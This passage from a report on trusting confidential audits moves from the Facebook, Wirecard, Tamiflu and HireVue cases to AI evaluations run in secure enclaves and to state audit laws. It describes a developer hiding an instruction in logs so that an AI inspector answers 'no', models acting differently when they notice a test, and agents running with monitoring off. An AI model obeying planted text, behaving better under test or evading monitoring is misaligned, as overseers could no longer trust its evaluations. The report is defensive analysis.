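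The clearest fault was in the scope. PwC examined a statement by Facebook's management, using criteria specific to the company. In a letter to the FTC that EPIC obtained, Facebook described its programme as nine assertions supported by 61 controls. A company could operate all 61 as described and still leave users exposed if none addressed the most serious risk. The verdict covered only Facebook's own list, though most people would have taken it to be about their privacy.

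Emails released to EPIC show FTC staff were concerned that PwC's 2015 report did not demonstrate how Facebook had dealt with the effect of acquisitions on its privacy programme. They had similar concerns about the 2017 report. Facebook replied that the programme covered acquired companies to the extent that it had built their technology into its own consumer products. Outsiders could not join this argument because they could not see what the assessment covered.

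PwC may also have lacked an important fact, if Facebook didn't tell it about Cambridge Analytica. If PwC did know, it misjudged what the incident implied about the controls. Readers who had only the redacted report had no good way to tell which had happened, although the two possibilities have opposite implications for how far to trust PwC's other work.

PwC's next assessment was much harsher. It found that Facebook had not properly designed or implemented its control for handling privacy incidents, including misuse of data by third parties, according to The Hill's *Latest audit faulted Facebook for failing to protect user privacy*. The weakness was already widely known, so the finding is poor evidence that PwC would have exposed it first, though it may show that PwC was willing to fail Facebook.

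The US government then alleged that Facebook had failed to maintain a reasonable privacy programme, partly because it did not systematically track the user data that millions of outside developers could collect (Department of Justice, 2019). Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion. The new order forbade assessors to rely primarily on management's assertions, which suggests that the FTC (2019) thought the earlier assessments had relied on them too heavily.

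A new assessor, Protiviti, delivered its first report in 2021. Protti (2021), Facebook's chief privacy officer for product, introduced it to the public in *Completing a Six-Month Independent Privacy Assessment*, writing that the agreement with the FTC had "already improved virtually every aspect" of how Facebook protected privacy. Protiviti called for "substantial additional work" in its summary, as quoted in MLex's *Facebook's comprehensive privacy improvements after US FTC order had gaps and weaknesses*. Both statements may be true, since a programme can improve a lot and remain inadequate. But MLex had to request the report, and it received a summary that Facebook and the FTC had heavily redacted.

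### Wirecard's missing €1.9 billion

Wirecard, a German payments company, collapsed in June 2020. It had claimed that much of its profit came from partner companies that processed card payments for customers Wirecard had referred to them. It also claimed that a trustee held large sums from this business on its behalf in *escrow accounts*. The accounting firm EY had audited Wirecard for more than a decade.

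After the *Financial Times* questioned whether some of the customers existed, Wirecard's supervisory board hired a second firm, KPMG, to investigate. KPMG's *Report Concerning the Independent Special Investigation* (2020) was inconclusive about whether the revenues from the partner business existed from 2016 to 2018. Bank statements confirmed €85 million of payments from the partners, about 8% of the money supposedly paid. For the other €1 billion or so, supposedly paid into escrow accounts, KPMG had only the trustee's confirmations of the balances.

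KPMG also reported that Wirecard supplied some documents months late and others not at all. Nearly everything arrived as electronic copies that KPMG could not authenticate. The trustee had ended its relationship with Wirecard and no longer answered the company's enquiries. Wirecard had told KPMG that no formal minutes existed for its 2016 and 2017 meetings with the partners, but EY produced such minutes four days before KPMG signed its report. Wirecard's management never provided the final written confirmation that KPMG had requested.

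Wirecard gave the public a very different account. On the morning it received the report, the company announced that KPMG had found no incriminating evidence of balance sheet forgery (Wirecard's *KPMG delivers report on special investigation* (2020)). Wirecard's chief executive, Markus Braun, told journalists there was no reason for "even the faintest doubts over account balances", according to the NZ Herald. A few days later, Wirecard's *Key aspects of the KPMG report on the independent special review* (2020) claimed that the revenues "have been verified" to the standard of an annual audit.

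The first of these claims could be defended as literally true, because an investigator who can't get the bank statements won't find a forgery in them. Readers could tell it was misleading only because Wirecard also published the report. Geoffrey Smith of Investing.com compared the company's statement with KPMG's complaints about missing information, and the share price fell by about a quarter that day. If Wirecard had published only its summary, as a developer could with a private AI audit, the result would have looked to investors like a pass.

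An inconclusive verdict can be strong evidence when the company could easily have supplied what was missing. Suppose an investor was 90% confident that the revenues were real, and expected a company with real revenues to fail to produce bank statements for them 10% of the time and a company with invented revenues to fail 95% of the time. Once she learned that the statements were missing, her confidence should fall to 49%, which is low enough to justify selling the shares even though KPMG's report reached no conclusion.

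In June, Wirecard announced that €1.9 billion it had claimed to hold in escrow was missing, according to the European markets regulator ESMA. The German parliament opened an inquiry and appointed an accountant, Martin Wambach, to examine EY's work. He found that EY had not properly pursued signs of fraud and had for years accepted confirmations from a trustee when it should have sought them from the bank. Parliament kept his report secret, but the newspaper *Handelsblatt* published it in November 2021. EY defended its work. In 2023 Germany's audit regulator fined the firm €500,000 and barred it for two years from taking on new audits of listed and other public-interest companies.

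EY's main fault was therefore poor judgement. It could have asked for better evidence or refused to sign, but it accepted documents from a source it had not tested. Its repeated passes also added less assurance than they seemed to, because each year's verdict relied on the same kind of confirmation. KPMG also had too little access, but it told readers about this.

KPMG's investigation of Wirecard shows that a large volume of evidence can mislead. Wirecard gave KPMG more than 200 million transaction records for December 2019, and KPMG's unfinished analysis had found no significant reason to doubt that they were authentic. For the earlier years, KPMG could match about 40% of the partner revenue almost fully to contracts. But the same people may have produced both the records and the contracts, so only the banks could show that the money existed.

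EY also saw two drafts of KPMG's report and warned Wirecard the day before publication that the text lacked "context" and could lead to wrong conclusions, according to City A.M.'s *EY told Wirecard that KPMG audit ‘risked misinterpretation’*. Showing a draft to the people it criticises is normal and often catches mistakes, but a reader who knew about EY's objection would have wanted to know whether it changed the text. METR tries to disclose this about its own drafts.

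### Tamiflu's unpublished trials

In the 2000s, governments stockpiled the anti-flu drug Tamiflu (oseltamivir) in case of a pandemic. Britain spent £424 million on it. One reason was a 2003 paper by Laurent Kaiser and colleagues, which pooled ten trials and reported that Tamiflu more than halved hospital admissions among people with confirmed flu. The drug's maker, Roche, had funded the trials, and some of its employees co-wrote the paper. Only two of the ten trials had appeared in full in scientific journals.

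Cochrane, a network that reviews medical evidence, relied on Kaiser's paper in a 2006 review. In 2009 Keiji Hayashi, a Japanese paediatrician, pointed out that Cochrane's conclusion about complications depended on eight trials that its reviewers had never seen. He discovered this by tracing the claim through the published references, without needing any confidential evidence. Cochrane's favourable verdict partly repeated Kaiser's result, although it had looked like independent support.

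The reviewers asked Roche for the data. Roche first offered it on the condition that they sign a confidentiality agreement and keep the agreement itself secret, and the reviewers refused. After several years and a public campaign by the *British Medical Journal*, Roche released the full *clinical study reports*, the detailed accounts that companies prepare for regulators, which run to hundreds or thousands of pages per trial. Tom Jefferson and colleagues published Cochrane's new review in 2014, using 20 trials of Tamiflu.

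The table compares the old claims with Cochrane's results and with a 2015 reanalysis of individual patients' data by Joanna Dobson and colleagues, which Roche funded indirectly.

| | Kaiser and colleagues, 2003 | Cochrane, 2014 | Dobson and colleagues, 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients counted | Those with confirmed flu | Everyone treated for flu symptoms | Those with confirmed flu |
| Admitted to hospital | 1.7% on placebo, 0.7% on Tamiflu | No clear difference | 1.7% on placebo, 0.6% on Tamiflu |
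| Chest complications | 10.3% on placebo, 4.6% on Tamiflu | Pneumonia about 1 percentage point rarer, but mostly from unverified diagnoses | 8.7% on placebo, 4.9% on Tamiflu |

Cochrane also found that Tamiflu shortened adults' symptoms from about 7 days to 6.3. About one extra person had nausea for every 28 adults treated with it, and one extra person vomited for every 22. A government deciding whether to stockpile the drug needed to compare this modest benefit and these common side effects with the large reduction in hospital admissions it had heard about.

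The full reports did not end the disagreement. Dobson and colleagues counted only people with confirmed flu and got results close to Kaiser's. Jefferson and colleagues objected to this, partly because Tamiflu seemed to affect the antibodies that doctors used to confirm the infection, so the infected people in the two groups might not be comparable. A doctor who treats patients before their test results arrive may also care more about the results for everyone who takes the drug. Admissions were rare in every group, so a few cases could change the percentages considerably. A 2023 meta-analysis again found no clear reduction in hospital admissions among outpatients with confirmed flu.

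The main fault was in publication, since the original investigators had the data and regulators could obtain much of it. The US drug regulator had been more cautious than Kaiser's readers, and its approved label stated that Tamiflu had not been shown to prevent serious bacterial complications. Outsiders who compared the label with the paper would have seen that two parties with good access to the evidence made different claims, which was a reason to doubt the more favorable one.

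Tamiflu is less clear than Wirecard on whether the first verdict was wrong, but it shows more clearly what full disclosure achieves. Before the release, outsiders could only decide whether to trust Roche. Afterwards, experts could argue about which patients to count and test each other's arguments.

### A summary that went further than the audit

HireVue sells software that scores recorded job interviews. In January 2021, it announced that it had stopped analysing applicants' faces, and it publicised an audit by ORCAA, a consultancy founded by the mathematician Cathy O'Neil. The announcement quoted the audit as concluding that HireVue's assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues".

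ORCAA's audit of HireVue covered only ready-made assessments for people applying for early-career jobs, often straight from university. Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution read the report and wrote that it did not support the conclusion that all of HireVue's assessments were unbiased. The audit had not covered facial analysis or software that predicted employees' performance, the uses critics had objected to most. To check this, readers had to get the report from HireVue, on terms that restricted what they could do with it.

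The audit itself may have been sound, but HireVue announced a verdict on one use of its software as if it applied to every use. The verdict supports claims about the other uses only to the extent that they share the same data, design and testing, and the announcement included little information for judging how much they do.

A customer could have caught this by asking which products and which applicants ORCAA had tested. The same question would have helped with Facebook, and answering it requires no confidential evidence. It would not have exposed Wirecard, whose auditors examined roughly the right thing but accepted bad evidence.

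### How often do confidential verdicts fail?

These cases are poor evidence of how often audits go wrong, because people remember them for going wrong. Newspapers don't report when an auditor correctly approves a company's accounts. Ten scandals might come from 50 false verdicts if journalists exposed one in five, or from 500 if they exposed one in 50. Outsiders usually don't know how many verdicts were issued or how likely a false one is to be exposed.

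Selection also distorts the picture of how audits fail, because outsiders mostly hear about failures that later events can expose. Missing money is eventually noticed when somebody has to pay a bill, and stolen data may turn up in an election campaign. Later events may not expose a false claim about an AI monitoring system.

Financial auditing is an obvious source for a base rate because regulators inspect auditors' confidential files. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the auditors of listed companies. In 46% of the audits it inspected in 2023 and 39% in 2024, it found that the auditor had not gathered enough appropriate evidence to support its opinion. For the four largest American firms, the figures were 26% and 20%.

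These rates are alarming, but they don't mean that 39% of the opinions were wrong. An auditor can skip a necessary test on accounts that happen to be accurate, and the PCAOB warns that a deficiency does not imply that the accounts contain a serious error. A clean inspection also doesn't prove that an opinion was right, because a clever fraud can deceive an auditor who did everything the standards require. The PCAOB selects many audits for inspection because they look risky, so the rates are probably higher than they would be for all audits.

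An outsider can still use the figures as a rough starting point for estimating the false-pass rate. If, pessimistically, a deficient audit would pass any claim and a proper audit passes 5% of false ones, a deficiency rate of 39% gives a false-pass rate of about 0.42, and a deficiency rate of 20% gives 0.24. If the auditor also passes 95% of true claims, a pass would raise the manager's credence from 0.70 to 0.84 at the higher deficiency rate and to 0.90 at the lower one. Deficient audits may be more common where the accounts are false, which would make both credences too high.

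No comparable body inspects audits of frontier AI, and there is no agreed standard for one to apply. Outsiders therefore can't assume that AI auditors, who have had less practice, do better than accountants.

Estimating how often verdicts are false requires an event that exposes many companies to scrutiny whether or not they did anything wrong. One such event was the collapse of Arthur Andersen, a large accounting firm, in 2002. Its clients had to find new auditors, who had good reason to examine the accounts they inherited closely. *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (2023), by Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, compares how much fraud came to light at Andersen's former clients and at other companies. From this comparison, it estimates that only about a third of corporate frauds are detected in normal times, and that about 10% of large listed American companies commit securities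 fraud in any year.

Almost all large companies receive a favourable audit opinion, so if 10% of them are committing fraud, a favourable opinion can raise an investor's confidence in a company's honesty only slightly above the 90% she started with. This calculation understates auditors' performance, because some securities fraud doesn't make the accounts false, and audits may deter some fraud. It also assumes that Andersen's clients were similar to other companies before Andersen collapsed.

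The Gujarat figures are closer to what an outsider needs, because the engineers checked both passes and fails and did not wait for a scandal. The false-pass rate of at least 65% comes from one badly designed market, and it would be unfair to apply it to AI auditors without further evidence. Before the trial, the plants, auditors and regulator all told Duflo and colleagues that the audits were unreliable, but nobody could say how unreliable until the engineers took their own readings.

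## Can technology prove an audit result without revealing the evidence?

Gujarat's engineers could check an auditor's reading by returning to the same chimney, but nuclear disarmament inspectors don't have that option. The inspectors need to be confident that an object due for dismantling is a real warhead, but the country that owns it (the host) can't let them learn how it is built. Glaser, Barak and Goldston's *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014) calls this a paradox.

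The older solution is an *information barrier*, a device that measures the warhead and displays only a green or red light. Inspectors may suspect that a device built by the host always shows green, and the host may suspect that one built by the inspectors secretly stores the measurements. Both sides therefore want to examine the device closely. In *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, Glaser and colleagues argue that information barriers make inspection systems much more complex and harder to certify. Similarly, readers of a one-word audit verdict see the result but can't examine how it was produced.

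### Comparing two warheads without learning their design

Glaser and colleagues proposed a method that never records the secret measurement. The host presents a reference item, which the inspectors accept as genuine, and a test item that it claims is identical. A machine fires neutrons through each item at a set of detectors, where the neutrons form countable bubbles. The pattern of bubbles would normally reveal the design, so the host privately adds bubbles to the detectors beforehand. It adds enough to each detector that it expects the reference item to bring the count to an agreed total, such as 5,000.

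| | Detector 1 | Detector 2 | Detector 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bubbles the host adds beforehand | 4,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 |
| Bubbles from a genuine warhead | 1,000 | 3,000 | 2,000 |
| Total for a genuine warhead | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Bubbles from a hoax | 1,000 | 4,000 | 2,000 |
| Total for a hoax | 5,000 | 6,000 | 5,000 |

The inspectors see only the totals. For a genuine warhead, every total is 5,000, whatever its design, so the inspectors learn nothing about how it is built. But they learn that the two items match, because a hoax would probably have produced a different total. Real counts vary randomly by about 70 either way at this level. An excess of 1,000 would be obvious, but one detector could not reveal a difference of 50.

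A dishonest host might put only 1,000 bubbles in the second detector, so that the hoax also gives 5,000. To prevent this, the host must prepare two sets of detectors, and the inspectors choose at random which set to use on which item. If they use the doctored set on the reference item, the second detector shows 4,000 and they catch the host. The host would always be caught if it doctored both sets or neither, so its best chance of escaping is one half per round, or 1 in 32 over five rounds. Glaser (2015) gave the inspectors' confidence as 50% after one round and 95% after five.

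That confidence is the chance of catching a hoax, not the probability that the warhead is genuine. An inspector who starts out giving the warhead a 10% chance of being genuine should raise that to 78% after it passes five rounds.

*A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016) reports a physical demonstration of the method. The detectors had no electronics, so neither side could hack them.

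The method can't show that the reference item is genuine. If the host supplies two identical fakes, they will match. *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) notes that every method based on a reference item has this weakness. Inspectors could reduce the risk by choosing the reference item themselves, for instance from a missile in service. Similarly, in an AI audit, the developer could submit one model for testing and give its customers another.

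### Secure enclaves and hardware attestation

For software, the closest thing to a sealed measuring device is a *secure enclave*, a part of a computer that the chip isolates from everyone, including the computer's owner. The chip encrypts the enclave's memory with a temporary key, which it destroys when the enclave stops.

The people who send secrets to an enclave also need to know which program it is running. The chip can prove this through *hardware attestation*, which relies on a type of fingerprint called a *hash*. A hash is a short number calculated from a file. Changing one character of the file changes the hash, and nobody can feasibly construct a different file with the same hash. Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, write the attestation as:

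attestation = Sign(hash of the program, nonce)

The chip signs with a secret key built into its hardware. The *nonce* is a random number that the person checking has just chosen, so nobody can pass off an old attestation as a new one. The chip's manufacturer publishes certificates that let anyone confirm the signature came from a genuine chip.

A hash is useful only to someone who knows which program it belongs to. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends publishing the program's source code in a form that always produces the same file, and so the same hash, no matter who builds it. Most outsiders can't inspect the code, but a single honest expert who rebuilds it and finds a mismatch can expose a substitution. In an ordinary confidential audit, no outside expert can repeat even this part of the work.

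An AI evaluation could then proceed as follows:

1. The developer publishes a hash of the model's weights, which commits it to that model without revealing it. The auditor publishes a hash of its secret test.
2. Both parties inspect the program that will run the test, then use attestation to check that the enclave is running it.
3. They send the weights and the test to the enclave in encrypted form, and the program checks them against the published hashes.
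4. The program runs the test. The enclave releases the score, signed together with the hashes of the program, model and test, then deletes everything else.

Anyone could check the signature without seeing the model or the questions. *Attestable Audits*, a 2025 paper by Schnabl and colleagues, proposed audits of this kind and tested a prototype on Meta's Llama 3.1 models.

### Google DeepMind's double-blind evaluation

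On 27 August 2026, Google DeepMind announced what it called the world's first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary frontier-class model. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) explains that outside testers previously had to show the developer their questions or obtain the model's weights. Developers rarely share weights, and showing them the questions can spoil the test.

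The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller models. AVERI, the auditing institute that Miles Brundage leads, tested it on questions from AILuminate, a set of safety tests run by the industry group MLCommons. The questions covered weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime, and no model had processed them before. The Singapore AI Safety Institute ran a second evaluation with its own secret questions about harmful content in a Singaporean context.

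AVERI's test ran on one Nvidia H100 chip in Google's cloud. According to Trask and colleagues, the encryption adds less than 5% to the computing work, though they take this figure from an earlier Nvidia article. Legal agreements and code review took more effort than the computing.

OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that the evaluators could not see the model's weights and Google could not see the questions or the model's responses. OpenMined is the nonprofit that supplied the software for exchanging and approving the code. It had tested the system with Anthropic and the UK's AI safety institute in 2024, but only on GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows of a public dataset, so neither party had real secrets to protect.

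Both sides also wanted to hide parts of their code, which made it harder for each to check what the other's code would do with its secrets. The solution was to restrict what the hidden code could do. A developer could hide how its code combined basic operations such as addition, and the auditor could approve the code without reading it because the enclave checked that every operation was on an approved list and that none could send data outside.

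The pilot did not fully achieve this. Rewriting Gemini to use only open-source components would have taken too much engineering, so some of Google's code was neither open to inspection nor limited to the approved list. AVERI knew and accepted this. Outsiders also couldn't rebuild the enclave's operating system and get an identical file, and Google's own services signed and verified the attestation.

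These gaps matter because enclaves are supposed to be secure unless the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer collude. In this pilot, Google was both the cloud provider and the model's owner, so AVERI's protection against Google depended partly on Google. The pilot is good evidence that a developer can avoid accidentally training on a secret test, but weaker evidence that an auditor could stop a developer from deliberately reading one.

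The public received an account of the method but no safety score. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reported that only AVERI's staff decrypted and graded Gemini's responses, and that they then gave Google a confidential report. The hardware could therefore verify how the responses were produced, but not AVERI's grading. If the partners never intended to publish a score, outsiders can't infer anything about Gemini's safety from its absence.

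The technology does not require anyone to publish a result. In Trask and colleagues' procedure, the two parties decide in advance whether one or both of them will receive the result, and whoever starts the enclave can switch it off. A developer could keep a bad score private unless a contract prevented it.

### Proofs that don't depend on a chip

A *zero-knowledge proof* lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything more. It relies on mathematics instead of trust in the chip's manufacturer. In an AI evaluation, the developer publishes a hash of its model's weights, runs the model on the test, and computes a proof that the answers came from those weights. Anyone can check the proof without having the weights. South and colleagues showed in 2024 how to use such proofs to verify that a model with secret weights had achieved a stated accuracy or fairness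 score on public data.

But the developer needs the questions to calculate the proof, so this method protects the model and not the test. The auditor could withhold the questions until the developer has published the hash. The developer could not then train that model on them, but the auditor would need new questions for the next model.

The main obstacle is the amount of computation required. Calculating a proof has historically taken many orders of magnitude more computation than running the model, according to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a May meeting that the research organisation FAR.AI co-hosted. Researchers have been narrowing the gap for two years, and the summary describes real-time proofs for frontier models as increasingly plausible in the coming years.

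Other cryptographic methods can hide both the model and the questions, but they are also slow. According to Duddu and He, language models run under cryptographic protection reportedly take hundreds of seconds per *token* (a word or part of a word). At 200 seconds per token, a 500-token answer would take about 28 hours, and a test requiring 1,000 such answers, one after another, would take more than three years.

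Enclaves are much faster, but they are harder to use with the largest models. The weights of the most powerful models take up several terabytes of memory, and the chip in the Gemini pilot had 80 gigabytes. A two-terabyte model would need at least 25 such chips to hold its weights, with encrypted connections between them. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, current systems are typically not practical for models of this size. Trask and colleagues plan to extend their method to groups of connected chips.

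### An AI model as a confidential inspector

In the evaluations described so far, the program only had to ask a model questions and record the answers. But much of an audit involves interpreting documents, which a fixed program does badly. Duddu and He credit Shumailov and colleagues with the idea of having a capable AI model do this inside an enclave. The developer and the auditor would agree on the model, the question and the permitted answers. The model would then read the confidential material, and the enclave would release only the answer.

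For example, the hospital manager's auditor could ask whether any agent at the developer had run for more than ten minutes with its monitoring off. A simple filter could block every output except "yes" and "no", so each run would release at most one bit of information, however badly the model behaved. Allowing "strong pass", "marginal pass" and "fail" instead would release only about 1.6 bits, so the manager could get the grade she needs while the developer's logs stayed secret.

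Answers in free text are riskier. Duddu and He found that running a model inside an enclave was not enough to protect confidential inputs, because the model could reveal them in its answers. They trained a model to resist repeating sensitive details and added a second component to detect and rewrite answers that still revealed them. They reported negligible leakage, and the model's performance on other tasks fell by less than six percentage points. They tested the system on answering questions about private documents, comparing private lists and searching private databases, which are all easier to score than a judgement about a developer's safety.

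A dishonest developer could also hide a sentence in its logs that instructs the model to answer "no". Both parties must be able to inspect the model, so the developer could practise on its own copy until the trick worked. As a defence, the parties could approve four models and have the enclave choose one at random after the logs arrive, much as the warhead inspectors choose between sets of detectors. A trick that works on only one model would then succeed a quarter of the time.

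An AI inspector can't verify that it has received every relevant log. A human evaluator inside the company might notice that one group of agents has no logs. The evaluator could therefore find out which records exist and connect the enclave to them. The AI inspector would then answer the agreed question every week, and the evaluator would return occasionally to check that the enclave was still receiving all the relevant records.

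### What a signed score leaves open

If the hardware is sound, a signed score proves that a particular program, given a particular model and test, produced a particular output, but not that the test measures safety. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR, in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), that it is very difficult to make sure results "tell us much outside of the specific settings" of a test. An enclave would produce a genuine pass even if the manager's auditor had tried only crude ways of switching off the monitoring.

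Signatures also don't stop a developer from running many tests and reporting only the best result. Trask and colleagues cite a leading developer that tested 27 private versions of its model on a public leaderboard, then published the top score. Even if an enclave had signed all 27 scores, the developer could still have published only one.

Customers also need to know that they are using the model that passed. If the developer ran its live service in enclaves too, each reply could come with an attestation containing the hash of the tested model. An independent party could instead rerun a sample of the questions on the tested model and compare the answers, but this is difficult because the same model can give slightly different answers to the same question. *AViD Workshop 2026* says that proving which model is running is achievable with current methods and notes that Anthropic has committed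 to building a prototype. For the manager, the hash would have to cover the monitoring software and its settings as well as the model.

A model may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. The Information reported that Anthropic found its Mythos model mentioned being tested more often than earlier models did. Keeping the questions secret stops the developer from preparing the model for them, but the model still has to read them and may recognise them as a test.

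Finally, the hardware may be vulnerable. Enclaves typically offer limited protection against sophisticated physical attacks, and in many audits the developer or its cloud provider will house the machines. Duddu and He excluded *side-channel attacks*, which infer secrets from clues such as a chip's timing or power use. An attacker who extracted a chip's signing key could sign any score for any model. A flaw in one type of chip could also affect many audits at once, so signed verdicts from the same type of chip are not fully independent evidence.

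### Which part of the false-pass rate falls?

In the manager's original case, the auditor passes 40% of false claims. The next table uses invented figures to divide those passes by cause and to show how they would change if the hardware worked perfectly. In the last column, the developer also proves that its customers use the system that passed.

| Why a false claim passes | Ordinary audit | Test in an enclave | Enclave and proof of the system in use |
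|---|---|---|---|
| The developer trained on the questions or altered the results | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| The test misses the fault | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| The model behaves better because it notices the test | 8% | 8% | 8% |
| Customers use a different system | 10% | 10% | 0% |
| Total false-pass rate | 40% | 30% | 20% |
| Manager's credence after a pass | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Value of the audit to the manager | 3.05 | 3.95 | 4.85 |

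The improvement depends on what she distrusted. If tampering and leaked questions accounted for 30 percentage points of the 40% false-pass rate, an enclave alone would cut the rate to 10%, and a pass would raise her credence to 0.96. If she worried only that the auditor's test was too easy, the enclave would not change her credence.

Secrecy can also make an audit more likely to fail a sound system. A developer that can't see the questions or responses can't point out an ambiguous question or a grading mistake. If this reduced the pass rate for true claims from 95% to 85%, the manager's probability that the claim is true after a pass from the enclave test would be 0.87 instead of 0.88, and the value of the audit to her would fall from 3.95 units to 3.25. The parties could recover some of this loss by letting the developer challenge a fail and having a second grader re-mark the disputed answers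 inside the enclave.

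## Which rules would make a confidential verdict more trustworthy?

An enclave can prove which test ran, but it takes a law or a contract to require a demanding test and make the developer publish the score. In 2026 Illinois became the third US state to adopt a comprehensive safety law for frontier AI, after California and New York. All three laws require large developers to publish a safety framework describing how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. According to the law firm Akerman, California and New York had no clear way yet to verify that developers follow their frameworks. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists a compulsory outside audit among the features Illinois added to the template the three laws share.

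Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires yearly audits from 2028 for frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act's rules on frameworks and disclosure, so a pass does not certify that any model is safe. But those rules ban materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which gives an auditor grounds to test whether the developer's safety claims are true.

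In September 2026 California passed two laws that regulate auditors but don't require anyone to hire one. Under *AB 1405* (reproduced by CalMatters, 2026), anyone who audits the controls a company needs to comply with state AI law must join a public register from 2029. Under *SB 813* (reproduced by GovBuddy, 2026), the state will designate auditors with proven expertise as "independent verification organizations".

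The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice, which requires them to use qualified outside evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they have searched and found nobody suitable.

The White House Accord of 29 September 2026 is also voluntary. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, writes that it calls for outside assessments but doesn't specify who may carry them out, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI assurance and would probably gain from stricter qualifications for assessors, but readers can check her description against the Accord's published text.

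| Rules | Who picks the auditor | What the public must receive | Who may redact | When they apply | Not settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer | A summary and a redacted audit report, within 30 days of the developer receiving it | The developer, which must describe and justify each cut where it safely can | Audits from January 2028 | Whether regulators can demand the unredacted report |
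| California AB 1405 | The developer | A register of auditors and their methods, but no audit reports | The auditor, when it describes its methods | January 2029 | Which auditing standards will count |
| California SB 813 | The developer, if it wants an audit | The state's criteria for designating auditors, but no verdicts | The auditor, in its yearly report to the state | Criteria due by January 2028 | What the criteria will be |
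| New York RAISE Act | No audit required | The developer's framework and safety disclosures | The developer | January 2027 | How the state will verify compliance |
| EU AI Act and Code | The developer, though the EU may appoint its own experts | A summary of the developer's risk report, where needed to assess or reduce risk | The developer | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 | How much a summary must contain |
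| White House Accord | The developer | Desai mentions no public report | Desai mentions no rule | Signed September 2026 | Who qualifies, and what counts as independent |

### Choosing and paying the auditor

Illinois forbids developers from making an auditor's pay depend on the result, and SB 813 sets the same condition for designated auditors. This stops the most direct kind of influence, but an auditor may still want next year's contract. Suppose an auditor earns $500,000 a year from a developer, expects to keep the work for four more years, and believes that failing the developer would end the contract. Failing the developer would then cost the auditor $2 million, even though the fee for each audit is fixed.

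The Gujarat trial dealt with this by assigning auditors at random and paying them from a central fund. A weaker remedy would be to appoint an auditor for five years and forbid the developer to dismiss it without a regulator's consent. The auditor might still soften its verdict in its last year to win reappointment, unless the rules also barred a second term.

Illinois and California define a conflict of interest differently. In Illinois, neither the developer nor the auditor may have a "financial interest" in the other. The Act doesn't define the term, so it might cover only shares, or also a joint business like the one between Accenture and Anthropic. California's AB 1405 covers any financial, business, employment or other relationship that could reasonably be expected to impair the auditor's independence. It also prevents auditors from judging systems or controls they helped build.

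An earlier version of California's bill would have barred auditors from taking a job with a client within 12 months of finishing the audit. The final law bars this only while the person is taking part in the audit, so a developer can hire them a week after they finish. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for moves in either direction between auditors and developers. Several of them work for evaluators or for an AI insurance company, which would gain from a larger auditing industry, but this recommendation would restrict those organizations' own staff.

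### Access to documents and people

Illinois gives auditors access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for their work, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer publishes. This is a stronger right than METR had in most of its reviews, because a developer that refuses may be breaking the law. The Act does not specify who decides what is necessary or mention interviews.

The law's whistleblower protection does not clearly cover interviews either. Safety staff may report a serious danger or a violation to the state, federal authorities or certain colleagues without retaliation, but the outside auditor is not on that list. An OpenAI employee who had watched three colleagues lose their jobs might answer a regulator's questions but not an auditor's. In the earlier example, that kind of fear raised the false-pass rate from 0.40 to 0.72. A legislature could easily add the auditor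 to the list.

Developers may also restrict how auditors take notes and whether they copy or keep documents. These restrictions protect secrets, but they make it harder for anyone to check the audit later. AB 1405 requires auditors to keep, for ten years, whatever they need to show the basis of their results. As a compromise, the developer could store the auditor's complete file in a locked archive, and the auditor could keep a hash of the file to detect any changes.

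### Checking the auditor's work

Re-checking lowers the false-pass rate only if an auditor loses something when a checker finds a mistake. In the example above, the auditor saves $2 million by passing a false claim. If a supervisor re-examines one audit in five and always recognises a false pass, the penalty has to exceed $10 million to outweigh that saving on average. If the supervisor recognises only half of the false passes it re-examines, the penalty has to exceed $20 million.

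Illinois's Act fines developers but sets no penalty for an auditor that approves a false claim. California can remove an auditor from its register. A specialist firm may fear removal more than a fine, because it would lose all its work on state compliance. But the state would usually act only after someone reported misconduct, and outsiders who can't see the evidence would struggle to notice it.

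A second auditor also works as a check if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose the hospital manager requires two auditors to pass a claim, and each passes 95% of true claims and 40% of false ones. If their errors are independent, two passes raise her credence from 0.70 to 0.93, and the audits are worth 4.88 units to her instead of 3.05. A rule that requires two audits should therefore make the auditors gather their evidence separately and keep their conclusions from each other until both have finished. None of the six sets of rules in the table requires a second auditor.

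### When should silence count as bad news?

Illinois will help outsiders notice a missing verdict. From 2027, large developers must file yearly disclosure statements, and the state will publish a list of those that have filed. From 2028, outsiders can compare that list with the audit reports on developers' websites.

The deadline is still a weakness because the 30 days start when the developer receives the report, so a difficult audit can stay unfinished for months without anyone breaking the publication rule. Suppose the manager thinks that 10% of passes and 60% of fails would still be unpublished six months after an audit began. If nothing has appeared by then, her credence should fall from 0.70 to 0.42. A fixed date for every report would leave fewer innocent explanations for a missing one, so its absence would be stronger evidence of a fail.

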